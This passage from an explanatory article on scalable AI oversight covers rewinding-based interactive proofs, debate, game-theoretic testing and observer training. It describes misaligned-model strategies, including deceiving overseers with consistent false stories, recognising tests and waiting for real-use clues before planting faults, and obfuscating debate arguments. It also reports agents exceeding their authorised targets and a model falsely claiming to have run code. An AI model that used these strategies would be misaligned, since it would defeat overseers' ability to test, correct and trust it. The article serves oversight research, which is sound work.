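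Later participants also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could take longer than 20 minutes, which few did. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% on average. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI answer does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

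Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence whenever they confirmed any part of an answer. This can make an overseer too confident. Suppose right answers contain ten true claims, and wrong answers contain nine true claims and one false one. The overseer starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the answer is right, then checks five of the claims at random and finds them all true. A wrong answer would pass this check half the time, so the odds should rise to 6 to 1, or an 86% chance that the answer is right. An overseer that doubles the odds with each confirmed claim reaches 96 to 1, or 99%, and may stop before checking the other five.

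Language models also do much of their thinking after they have settled on an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after reaching their final answer, partly to check or rephrase it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which covers six open models, found that later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged and, when they did change it, lowered it more often than they raised it. These models were solving problems themselves, so the figures may differ for models that judge other models' work.

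### When more time should help

More time should help most when an error leaves a trace that the overseer can check. Suppose a share q of errors leave a trace that this overseer would recognise, and each hour of checking has a chance h of finding it. After t hours, the chance of catching an error is

q × [1 − (1 − h)^t]

Suppose q, the share of errors the overseer could catch with unlimited time, is 90%, and h, its chance of catching each of those errors in any given hour, is 30%. The overseer then catches 27% of all errors after one hour and 75% after five. If q is only 20% and h is unchanged, it catches 6% after one hour and 17% after five, and it can never catch more than 20%. Better tests or a concept new to the overseer can raise that limit. The overseer might learn such a concept from a copy of the supervised model that the developer has trained as an observer.

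Honest mistakes leave signs that may be missing when a model is deceptive. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants ended up right in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model or pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions. A capable, deceptive model would try to keep its story consistent. A failed test or a wrong calculation is a more reliable sign, because it doesn't depend on what the model says.

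The overseer also needs evidence from outside its own reasoning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces different attempts and there is a reliable way to evaluate them. Longer reasoning does not in itself improve results, and without these conditions it may only repeat or enlarge a mistake. The students' grades that corrected Claude Opus 4's predictions were outside evidence of this kind.

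Access to tools does not guarantee such evidence. Lee and colleagues gave models search tools and calculators. The tools improved results on clean problems, but when there was distracting material, models with tools did worse than models without them. The models relied too much on the tools' output. An overseer has a similar problem when it checks a supervised model's report against files the same model wrote, since the files may repeat the report's errors.

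Good evidence doesn't help an overseer that cannot interpret it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a panel of language models was given the correct answer and assessed other models' reasoning about security flaws in code. For one of the three models assessed, the panel's labels fully matched the human labels 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the most common labels.

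The order in which an overseer works may matter as much as how long it works. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave a first answer before they saw the model's, but still moved towards its wrong answers. However, their first answers were little better than guesses. An overseer could also do its own research, or at least list what to check, before it sees the model's conclusion. Only the group of ten did their research without seeing the model's answer, and the study did not compare longer research with shorter. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments that give judges extra time or computation specifically when their first belief is wrong.

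## What rewinding and copying a model allow in theory

A deceptive model has to keep its answers consistent, and an overseer can make this much harder by restoring the model to the same earlier state before every question. The model then has to answer each question with no memory of its other answers. Researchers can use the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science, to work out how much this helps the overseer.

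### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. The prover corresponds to the supervised model and the verifier to the overseer. A useful proof needs two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier, except with a small probability. The highest probability that any cheating prover can achieve is the soundness error.

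In a standard example, the prover claims that two networks have different structures, which could take the verifier far too much work to check directly. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles the labels on its points, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network could have come from either, so even a prover far more capable than the verifier can only guess. One round therefore has a soundness error of 1/2, and a false claim survives 20 rounds about once in a million times.

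This works because the networks have a precise mathematical definition. But much of what an overseer checks depends on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Theorists represent that judgement by an oracle, a black box that answers questions. An oracle can also stand for a database, the web or a laboratory test. The best-known theorems about interactive proofs do not hold when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle, so work on oversight needs proofs that hold for any oracle. It also needs proofs in which the verifier rarely consults the oracle, because each question may require a human judgement.

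### What a prover can do with its memory

Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, so any map of them that uses only three colours must give two neighbours the same colour. Suppose a prover claims to have a three-colour map where no neighbours match, and the verifier has time to ask about only two countries. A prover that remembers its answers is never caught, because it can choose each colour when asked, without having a finished map. If it has said red for France, it can say blue for Germany.

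Now suppose the verifier asks about France, restores the prover to its state before the question, and then asks about Germany. The prover has no record of the first question, so its possible answers amount to a fixed list with one colour per country, and every such list gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour. There are six borders, so a verifier that picks one at random catches the lie at least one time in six. After 25 random picks, the chance of missing it is about 1%. With four countries the verifier could ask about all of them, but the same reasoning applies to a map with millions of regions.

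Provers that cannot communicate are in the same position as a rewound one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) call questioning independent copies of a model "cross-examination". They note that an overseer can do this by running several copies or by removing the earlier messages from one model's input.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prove that rewinding one prover and separating several allow a verifier to check the same claims. But converting a rewinding proof into one with two separate provers weakens it. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, repeats a random one to the other, and rejects if the answers differ. It may well repeat a question on which they happen to agree. If the rewinding proof has soundness error e and uses q questions, the two-prover version guarantees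 only

1 − (1 − e)/q

With e = 1/3 and q = 100, this is 99.3%, and the verifier would have to repeat the whole procedure about 165 times to bring it back down to 1/3. An overseer avoids this loss if it can start a fresh copy from the saved state for every question, because such a copy is equivalent to a rewound model.

Rewinding forces a prover to be consistent, but it doesn't force it to be honest. A lie about the four countries can't be consistent, but for most claims a model could work out a false story in advance and stick to it. In those cases, the verifier has to check part of the story against the oracle.

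### A record that the prover cannot change

Guan and colleagues combine both kinds of check. In one of their examples, a model has to decide from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Suppose there is a known procedure for this, which asks an expert thousands of yes-or-no questions and combines the answers. The overseer knows the procedure but cannot afford to ask the expert everything. In outline, the proof has six steps:

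1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle, every answer and every intermediate result.
2. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which makes the encoded versions of any two different records differ in many places. It keeps the encoded record instead of sending it.
3. The verifier saves the prover's state.
4. The verifier asks for a few entries to check that the record is consistent, meaning that the claimed output follows from the recorded answers. It restores the saved state before each question, so the prover cannot adjust the record to suit the questions.
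5. The verifier picks some of the recorded oracle questions at random, puts them to the oracle itself, and compares the answers with the recorded ones.
6. It accepts the output only if every check succeeds.

The full version has several rounds and saves the state in each. Without the encoding, a prover could hide one false step among millions of true ones, and a few random readings would probably miss it. The encoding spreads the effect of a false step across the whole record. Once the record passes the consistency check, the output can be wrong only if some recorded oracle answers are wrong.

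The number of wrong answers depends on how robust the computation is. A computation is ε-robust on an input if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. In symbols, let x be the input, N the number of oracle questions, and w a list of answers that may contain mistakes. The output is C(x, w) if the computation uses the list, and C^O(x) if it uses the real oracle. The condition is

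C(x, w) = C^O(x) whenever w contains at most εN wrong answers

If 100 people vote and 70 say yes, for example, a majority survives 19 changed votes but not 20, so the result is 0.19-robust.

A prover with a wrong output and a consistent record must therefore have recorded wrong answers to more than a fraction ε of the oracle questions. If the verifier checks t of them at random, the chance that it misses every wrong answer is at most

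(1 − ε)^t

With ε = 0.3 and t = 80, this is about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion. The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so 80 checks are as good for a billion answers as for a thousand. But the number of checks rises quickly as robustness falls:

| Robustness ε | Checks for an error of 1% | Checks for an error of 2⁻⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 2,828 |
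| 0.001 | 4,603 | 28,405 |

At six minutes per check, a person could do 13 in an afternoon, while 459 would take about 46 hours.

The main theorem covers any robust computation with n bits of input, m bits of output and S steps, as long as its questions to the oracle are short. O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", and Õ(…) also ignores factors that grow only as fast as powers of a logarithm. The guarantees are:

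- a soundness error of at most 1/3, even against a prover with unlimited computing power
- verifier time of Õ(n + m + 1/ε), with O(1/ε) questions to the oracle
- prover time of O(n + m + S) + Õ(1/ε)
- O(log(n + m + S)) rounds of questions

The overseer's work depends on the length of the input and output and on the robustness, but hardly on the length of the computation. An honest model does at most a constant multiple of the work that the computation requires, plus a little for answering questions. Repeating the proof 26 times, restoring the model to its initial state each time, reduces the error from 1/3 to below 2⁻⁴¹. The overseer must read a full description of the computation once, because two computations that differ in a single step can give different outputs. It can then reuse this preparation for every new input.

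### Which tasks are robust

Guan and colleagues took the idea of robustness from *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition when the oracle stands for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few changed answers would overturn is not very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many other tasks robust.

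Redundancy doesn't solve the problem in the paper's introductory example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages and one person judges each, changing one answer changes the verdict, so the computation has no robustness. If five people judge each passage, there are 5,000 answers, but changing three of them is enough to reverse the majority on one passage and therefore the verdict. The computation tolerates two changes in 5,000, which makes ε 0.0004, and the verifier would need more than 11,000 random checks for an error of 1%. Having one person read all 1,000 passages would be quicker. Majorities protect against random mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on a single passage.

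Software may often resemble the contract, since one faulty line can cause harm. Estimates and scores that average many judgements are better candidates for robust tasks. Chen and colleagues list which realistic oversight tasks are robust as a question for further study.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured how much computing their method requires on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views and output whether more than half of the guesses were for a given digit. The researchers used 50 images and calculated the robustness of each computation exactly. The median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, so the number of checks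 hardly changed. The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

| Oracle answers in the computation | Oracle questions by the verifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 76 | 46× | 117× |
| 2²² (4.2 million) | 76 | 1.17× | 61× |
| 2²⁴ (16.8 million) | 78 | 0.39× | 59× |
| 2²⁶ (67.1 million) | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

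Across all ten sizes, the median number of questions was between 74 and 80, and the soundness error was below one in a trillion. The verifier was slower than direct evaluation for small computations and became faster only at about seven million oracle answers.

The times make the method look worse than it would be with a human oracle, because the classifier's answers came from a table lookup that took a fraction of a nanosecond. If each answer took a human six minutes, even the smallest computation would need over 25 hours of human time, compared with less than eight hours for the verifier's 76 questions.

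The experiment is weaker evidence that anyone needs the method. For a simple majority vote, the verifier could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a prover is useful when a computation does more with the answers than count them, or when later questions depend on earlier answers, and neither was true of their test computations. They also selected images with a robustness of at least 1/8 at the smallest size. The reported runs used honest provers, so the claim that cheating fails rests on the mathematics. They did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although the method restores it before every question and, with a large model, each restore means copying its state.

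A second test, without an oracle, compared rewinding with the usual way of stopping a prover from changing its record. Normally, the prover commits to the record by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of it before learning which entries the verifier will request. Replacing the fingerprints with rewinding in Flock, a leading system of this kind, made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Some of the speedup came from not computing fingerprints, and the rest came from limiting the prover's attempts. Flock needs a very large safety margin because a prover on its own machine can retry in private until it gets lucky. A rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it.

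Rewinding also does not rely on cryptography, which rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues point out that AI is casting doubt on such assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about hard problems, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works only if those results are right.

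### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate handles the contract easily because an opponent only has to point to the bad passage. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one prover first describes the state of the computation at its midpoint. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and the opponent picks that half. The provers then divide that half in the same way. About 20 divisions reduce a computation of a million steps to a single step, which the verifier can check with a fixed number of oracle questions. A simpler version uses cross-examination, in which the first prover writes out the whole computation, the opponent names the place where it went wrong, and the verifier checks only that place. The method is called "doubly-efficient debate" because an honest prover can win with a modest amount of computation even if its opponent has unlimited computing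 power.

People do not always agree, so the paper also covers oracles that answer at random. In its example, a prover reviewing research on caffeine and learning predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent objects, real raters judge the study, and the prover wins if its prediction was close enough. This version needs a condition much like robustness, which is that a slight change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much.

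The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. It may still be enormous. With K = 1, the protocol tests the disputed prediction to within 1/600, and the paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements. The researchers were proving that a limit exists, not designing a practical procedure. In this kind of theorem, "constant" means only that the number of judgements doesn't grow with the task.

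Some debates fail even when one debater is honest. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims that are extremely hard to check. The honest debater may know there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it arose naturally in experiments. The 2023 version of debate avoids it by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting every detail of the code.

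*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job instead. The prover still divides the question into subclaims, but the opponent only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose an estimate it considers wrong and say whether that estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. If the argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate, the opponent can win by giving low estimates, because the prover cannot show that any particular one is unreasonable. The opponent needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

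This creates a risk for honest provers. Suppose a correct argument needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, and the opponent rates each at 99%. If the subclaims are independent, these estimates make the whole argument only 37% likely, although each is off by just one percentage point. To be sure of winning, an honest prover has to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Correct but unstable arguments lose. The researchers accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish them from false ones. An earlier preprint's definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

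*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, there is little limit on what else the winning debater can convey to the judge.

### What each method asks the overseer to trust

The weakest point of debate is its assumption that one prover is truthful, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same model.

Chen and colleagues therefore use a single prover that may be dishonest. Their verifier does not rewind the prover, so it needs another way to stop the prover from changing its record. In their main proof, the prover sends checksums of its record at the start. When some oracle questions depend on the answers to others, the verifier works back through the record one level at a time.

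This costs the verifier a great deal. Let N again be the number of oracle questions, d the number of levels they form, and D the depth of the computation, meaning the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Apart from logarithmic factors and the cost of a smaller soundness error, the verifier asks the oracle about d/ε questions and takes time of about

d × (εND + 1/ε + n)

The first term grows with the length of the computation. The verifier can shrink this term by using a smaller ε than the true one, but then it has to ask more questions. For the largest digit computation, with 67 million oracle answers, if D is 30 and d is 1, the ε that minimises the verifier's time leads to roughly 45,000 oracle questions, compared with 80 in the experiment with rewinding. Chen and colleagues also offer a much more efficient version that uses cryptographic fingerprints, but it protects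 only against provers that cannot break the cryptography.

Rewinding avoids both the extra work and the cryptography, but the overseer has to control the machine the model runs on. A company has that control over models on its own computers, but a customer who wants to check another company's model may not.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes a further option in which the oracle signs its answers. A doctor, for instance, could attach a digital signature to each medical judgement. The verifier can then confirm that a recorded answer is genuine without asking the doctor again. This works whether or not the computation is robust, and it can keep the patient's records private. But a human oracle would have to answer and sign every question in the computation, so signatures save the overseer's time without reducing the human judgement needed. They are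 better suited to oracles such as databases and laboratory instruments.

| Method | What the overseer relies on | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | One of two provers is truthful | A constant number |
| One prover (Chen and colleagues) | The computation is robust | About d/ε |
| One prover with fingerprints (Chen and colleagues) | The computation is robust and the cryptography holds | About 1/ε |
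| Rewound prover (Guan and colleagues) | The computation is robust and the prover keeps no other memory | About 1/ε |
| Signed answers (Chiesa and colleagues) | The signer is honest and the cryptography holds | The prover has to ask all of them |

### When the checker makes mistakes

Except in the version of debate with random answers, these proofs treat the oracle's answers as correct. If the oracle is a person who misjudges a question, an honest prover has to record the mistaken answer. The methods therefore reduce how much human judgement oversight needs, but they don't improve that judgement.

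Honest models could also fail the checks. In theory, the prover consults the same oracle as the verifier, but in practice a model would have to predict what people would say. If it predicts correctly 99% of the time, all 80 random checks will match only 45% of the time, so the verifier will reject an honest record more often than not. If the verifier instead allowed up to eight mismatches, it would almost always accept this model's honest records, while a record with 30% wrong answers would pass less than once in 10,000 times. This rule is safe for a robust computation, because a few wrong answers don't change its output.

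Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a human verifier who sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, every bungled check passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

1 − c(1 − q)

For random checks of a computation with ε = 0.3, q is 0.7. If the person gets 90% of checks right, a false claim's chance of passing each check rises only to 0.73, and reducing the error to 1% takes 15 checks instead of 13. Mistakes do more harm to true claims, because a single failed check ends the review and each additional check is another chance to fail. With 15 checks at 90% reliability, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is 21%, even if the model answers every question perfectly.

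The formula holds only if the person is at least this reliable whatever the model answers. That is hard to guarantee when the model can predict which errors people will miss. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions.

### Where the guarantees stop

No efficient method can check every computation that uses an oracle. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an enormous table of random zeros and ones, in which the prover claims that some row contains only zeros. Suppose the prover names a row with 1,000 entries, one of which is a 1. Because the entries are random, the 999 zeros give no information about where the 1 is or whether it exists, and a verifier that reads ten entries will miss it in 99% of cases. In 2025, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that questioning the prover cannot solve this problem,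 even if the verifier only needs protection against provers with limited computing power. Debate, robustness and signatures are extra assumptions that make such cases manageable.

The verifier must also have a description of the computation, including which steps and questions would determine the answer, even if it could never work through them all. An audit with written rules may meet this requirement, but a company that asks a model for a new scientific theory has no such description. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify work that nobody knows how to do.

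Rewinding also requires the verifier to reset all the storage that a cheating prover can access, and Guan and colleagues emphasise that soundness fails otherwise. In the map example, a prover that could look up its answer about France would again be free to choose a different colour for Germany. The saved state therefore has to include everything the model can write to and later read, such as files, databases and messages to other systems, as well as the random numbers it uses. This is fairly easy for a language model that only answers questions, because the overseer decides what text it receives each time. It is much harder for an agent that has worked for hours on several machines. Copies that an overseer believes to be separate may also communicate.

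The theorems' tiny error probabilities apply only if this condition holds. If there is a 1% chance that the overseer has overlooked some storage, the risk of accepting a false claim could be about 1%, however many entries the overseer checks.

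## Questioning copies of a real model

Rewinding stops a prover from adapting its story to the questions, but the proofs cover only claims about well-defined computations. Developers often have a vaguer question, such as whether a model would misbehave given a good opportunity. They can still ask thousands of copies that question, and optimists think this gives them far more control over a model than an employer has over an employee.

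Developers choose everything a model reads during a test. They can try millions of situations and restore the model exactly after each one, so that no experiment affects the next. A company that suspects an employee of theft can set a trap only once or twice, and the employee may notice, will remember it, and can resign or sue. Copies also make the research more worthwhile, because the result would apply to every copy. Nobody would spend $50 million to control one person perfectly, but the same sum could be a bargain for a model.

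*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives good examples of such experiments. The researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, whether someone who hadn't tipped when collecting a takeaway was in the wrong. It answered no in 14 of 15 samples. When the user added the opinion that the person was in the wrong, it answered yes in 4 of 5. Either answer looks reasonable alone, and only the comparison shows that the model was deferring to the user. The researchers also collected 100 estimates of the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. When they told the model that a high estimate would send money to a bad cause, its estimates shifted downwards, which no single estimate could have revealed.

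In these experiments, the model had little reason to hide what it was doing. A model that expects tests might choose its behaviour with them in mind, and game theory can help work out how useful the tests would then be.

### Checking a copy before trusting the model

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told it to steal everything, in which case Alice loses her savings and Bobble gets $150,000. Alice expects the theft, so she declines. Bobble then lets her pay $7,000 to run a copy of the system and learn exactly what it will do. The system cannot tell that it is in a simulation, or at least cannot act differently because of it.

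Alice won't always pay for the simulation. If Bobble were always honest, she could save the fee by trusting it blindly, but if she always did that, Bobble would steal. They can reach an equilibrium in which Bobble steals with probability d and Alice simulates with probability s. Simulating must save Alice, on average, as much as it costs, so 100,000 × d = 7,000 and d is 7%. Stealing must earn Bobble the same on average as honesty, so 150,000 × (1 − s) = 25,000 and s is 5/6. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, when both would otherwise have got nothing.

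A lower fee helps by making Bobble more honest, not by making Alice simulate more often. At $1,000, Bobble steals only 1% of the time, while Alice still simulates five times in six. Kovařík and colleagues prove that both sides can benefit from cheap simulation whenever a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. When the players' interests are directly opposed, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also hurt both sides, for example if a partner refuses to start a project because simulation would reveal their password.

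A language model chooses its words partly at random, so running a copy may show only how often the model misbehaves, not what it will do next. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Alice decides whether to trust an AI system supplied by Bob. Cooperation earns each side $20,000, and a theft costs Alice $100,000. Once Alice has paid to simulate the system and learn the odds, she will trust it if it cooperates more than five times in six, because she still expects a small profit. Bob therefore has no reason to supply a more honest system than that. Alice's profit then doesn't cover the simulation fee, so she doesn't simulate, and the outcome is the same as if simulation were unavailable.

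Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the system partially, with less to gain and less to lose, and the system can't detect how much she trusts it. If partial trust could gain her $10,000 or lose her $25,000, Bob's system has to cooperate about 88% of the time to earn full trust. That leaves Alice with almost $6,000 before subtracting the $2,000 fee. An overseer that can offer limited permissions may therefore get more from testing than one that can only grant full access or none.

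### When a test looks like the real task

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) lets the model choose how it will behave, whereas in these games somebody else chooses. The model faces the same decision, between a good and a bad action, in each of N tests and again in real use. It knows the rules but remembers no earlier episode and can't tell a test from real use, so it has to take the bad action with the same probability p every time. An aligned model always takes the good action. A misaligned one cares only about real use, where it prefers the bad action. The overseer recognises every bad action in a test, but can punish the model only by not using it.

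Suppose that a misaligned model gets 1 point for a bad action in real use, v points for a good one, and nothing if the overseer doesn't use it. If a single bad action in testing rules it out, it expects to get

(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)v]

The first factor is its chance of passing and the second is what it gets if it passes. The total is highest when

p = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − v)]

or when p = 0, if the formula gives a negative number. The results depend heavily on v:

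| Value to the model of behaving well in real use (v) | Tests | Share of bad actions | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 10 | 27% | 4% |
| −0.25 | 100 | 21% | Under 1 in a billion |
| 0 | 10 | 9% | 39% |
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 8% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0% | 100% |

A model that would rather sit idle than behave well almost always fails a long series of tests. A model that even slightly prefers behaving well to sitting idle passes one, but only by behaving well every time, including in real use. An indifferent model has about a 37% chance of passing however many tests there are, but each extra test makes it misbehave less.

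Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply the indifferent case to a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests and then writes 10,000 programs. A misaligned assistant plants a fault in about one program in a thousand, so if it passes the tests, it plants about ten. If the overseer initially put the chance of misalignment at 50%, a perfect test record should lower that estimate only to 27%. If a misaligned assistant instead misbehaved at a fixed rate of 1%, the same record would lower the estimate to less than 1 in 20,000.

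An overseer might be willing to use a misaligned model that behaves well often enough. With v at −0.25, the model will never choose to behave well more than 80% of the time, because deployment would then be worse for it than sitting idle. If a bad action harms the overseer more than four times as much as a good one helps, the overseer should try to exclude the model. If a bad action does less harm than that, the overseer can do better by setting the pass mark just under 80% good actions. With enough tests, almost every misaligned model then passes, but it behaves well nearly 80% of the time.

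The lower pass mark requires the overseer to make a binding promise. If even a misaligned model behaved well enough to be worth using, the overseer would want to use it whatever the tests showed, so without the promise the model would lose its reason to behave. Excluding models after one bad action needs no promise, because the overseer would want to do that anyway.

Chen and colleagues compare this with letting the model remember everything but keeping the number of tests secret. If the overseer draws that number at random from 0 to 99, a model that misbehaves at the first opportunity fails 99 times in 100. But when the number is 0, the overseer must release the model untested, and it may refuse. The researchers prove that unless the overseer can commit in advance to following the draw, such tests are no better than deciding on its initial impression of the model. Wiping the model's memory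 avoids the problem, although they note that repeatedly simulating a model with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems have welfare. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that forgetting isn't always a disadvantage for the model, using a game in which giving an AI player full memory hurts both sides.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the model can't tell tests from real use. Exclusion can still work with imperfect tests, as long as every clue the model might see in real use also appears regularly in testing. A clue that appears only in real use is much worse, because the model can behave perfectly until it sees one. For the indifferent coding assistant, waiting is the best strategy if such a clue appears in more than about one real use in a thousand. If the clue appears in one real use in a hundred, the assistant passes every test and then plants about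 100 faults. Adding tests doesn't help, and makes waiting more attractive.

Clues that appear only in tests do less damage. The model behaves well when it sees one, but when it sees none, it still can't be sure that the task is real. The overseer can therefore still catch it misbehaving in a test that contains no clue.

An overseer's lack of skill also limits all these tests. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned model has no reason to behave well if it can do harm that the overseer mistakes for good work.

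### Whether real models recognise tests

For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute asked models to sort records of coding work into tests and real use. When the tests were ordinary tasks, every model did about as well as chance. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell real use from tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research.

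Ordinary work rarely offers a chance to do serious harm, so tests that offer one stand out. The institute compared its sabotage tests with harmless real use, but an overseer needs to know whether a model can tell a staged opportunity for harm from a real one. A model that can't may treat every opportunity as a probable trap and pass up the real ones too. Recognising tests would then spoil the measurement without making the model more dangerous.

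System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, suggest that models often recognise tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, even where the model had written nothing about it. An overseer who reads only what a model writes would therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test.

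More variants of a test may not help if the model recognises the underlying story. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios. The set contained many variants of only three stories, and the model often wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic assumed that the model also suspected a test in many runs where it didn't write this, and did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real situation.

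GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. After agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. A critic objected that the situation was contrived and that, about half the time, Astra's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Astra may be less inclined than Sol to go beyond its target, or it may have been better at recognising the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

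OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in front of the model "metagaming". It is harmless by itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring, and it may disappear from the written reasoning during training while still affecting behaviour. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot, in general, prove good motives. This gives overseers another reason to look for evidence inside the model.

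### Training a copy to report on the model

A model's account of its behaviour is not reliable. In one conversation from the study of introspective oversight, Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and maintained the claim when the user asked about it. The researchers therefore trained the same model in a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant that talks to users. Training rewards the assistant for being helpful, among other things, but rewards the observer only for accuracy. Because the two roles share weights, the observer can use both the text of the assistant's answer and the computation that produced it.

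Training had two stages. In the first, the observer learned from about 50,000 examples. In half of them, it had to predict something about the assistant's response to a prompt. In the other half, the researchers told the assistant to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction.

In the second stage, the researchers used rewards to teach the observer to reason before answering. The observer had to predict how changing a prompt would affect the assistant's behaviour, or pick out a true description of the assistant's next response from options based on other models' responses. The researchers checked its predictions by sampling the assistant repeatedly. In both stages, they also trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour.

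They then tested the observer on five kinds of problem that were not in its training:

- changing an answer to please the user
- giving false answers to questions that come with a harmful purpose
- cheating on coding tasks
- claiming to be human or to have run code
- letting irrelevant values influence an estimate

The score is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher rating than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the mean scores when no method reasoned before answering:

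| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant reporting on itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Decoder reading the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

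The observer's lead was largest on answers that pleased the user and estimates influenced by values. It did about as well as the best alternative on false claims about being human or running code, and slightly worse on questions with a harmful purpose. The results on cheating are less certain because that test had only 40 items.

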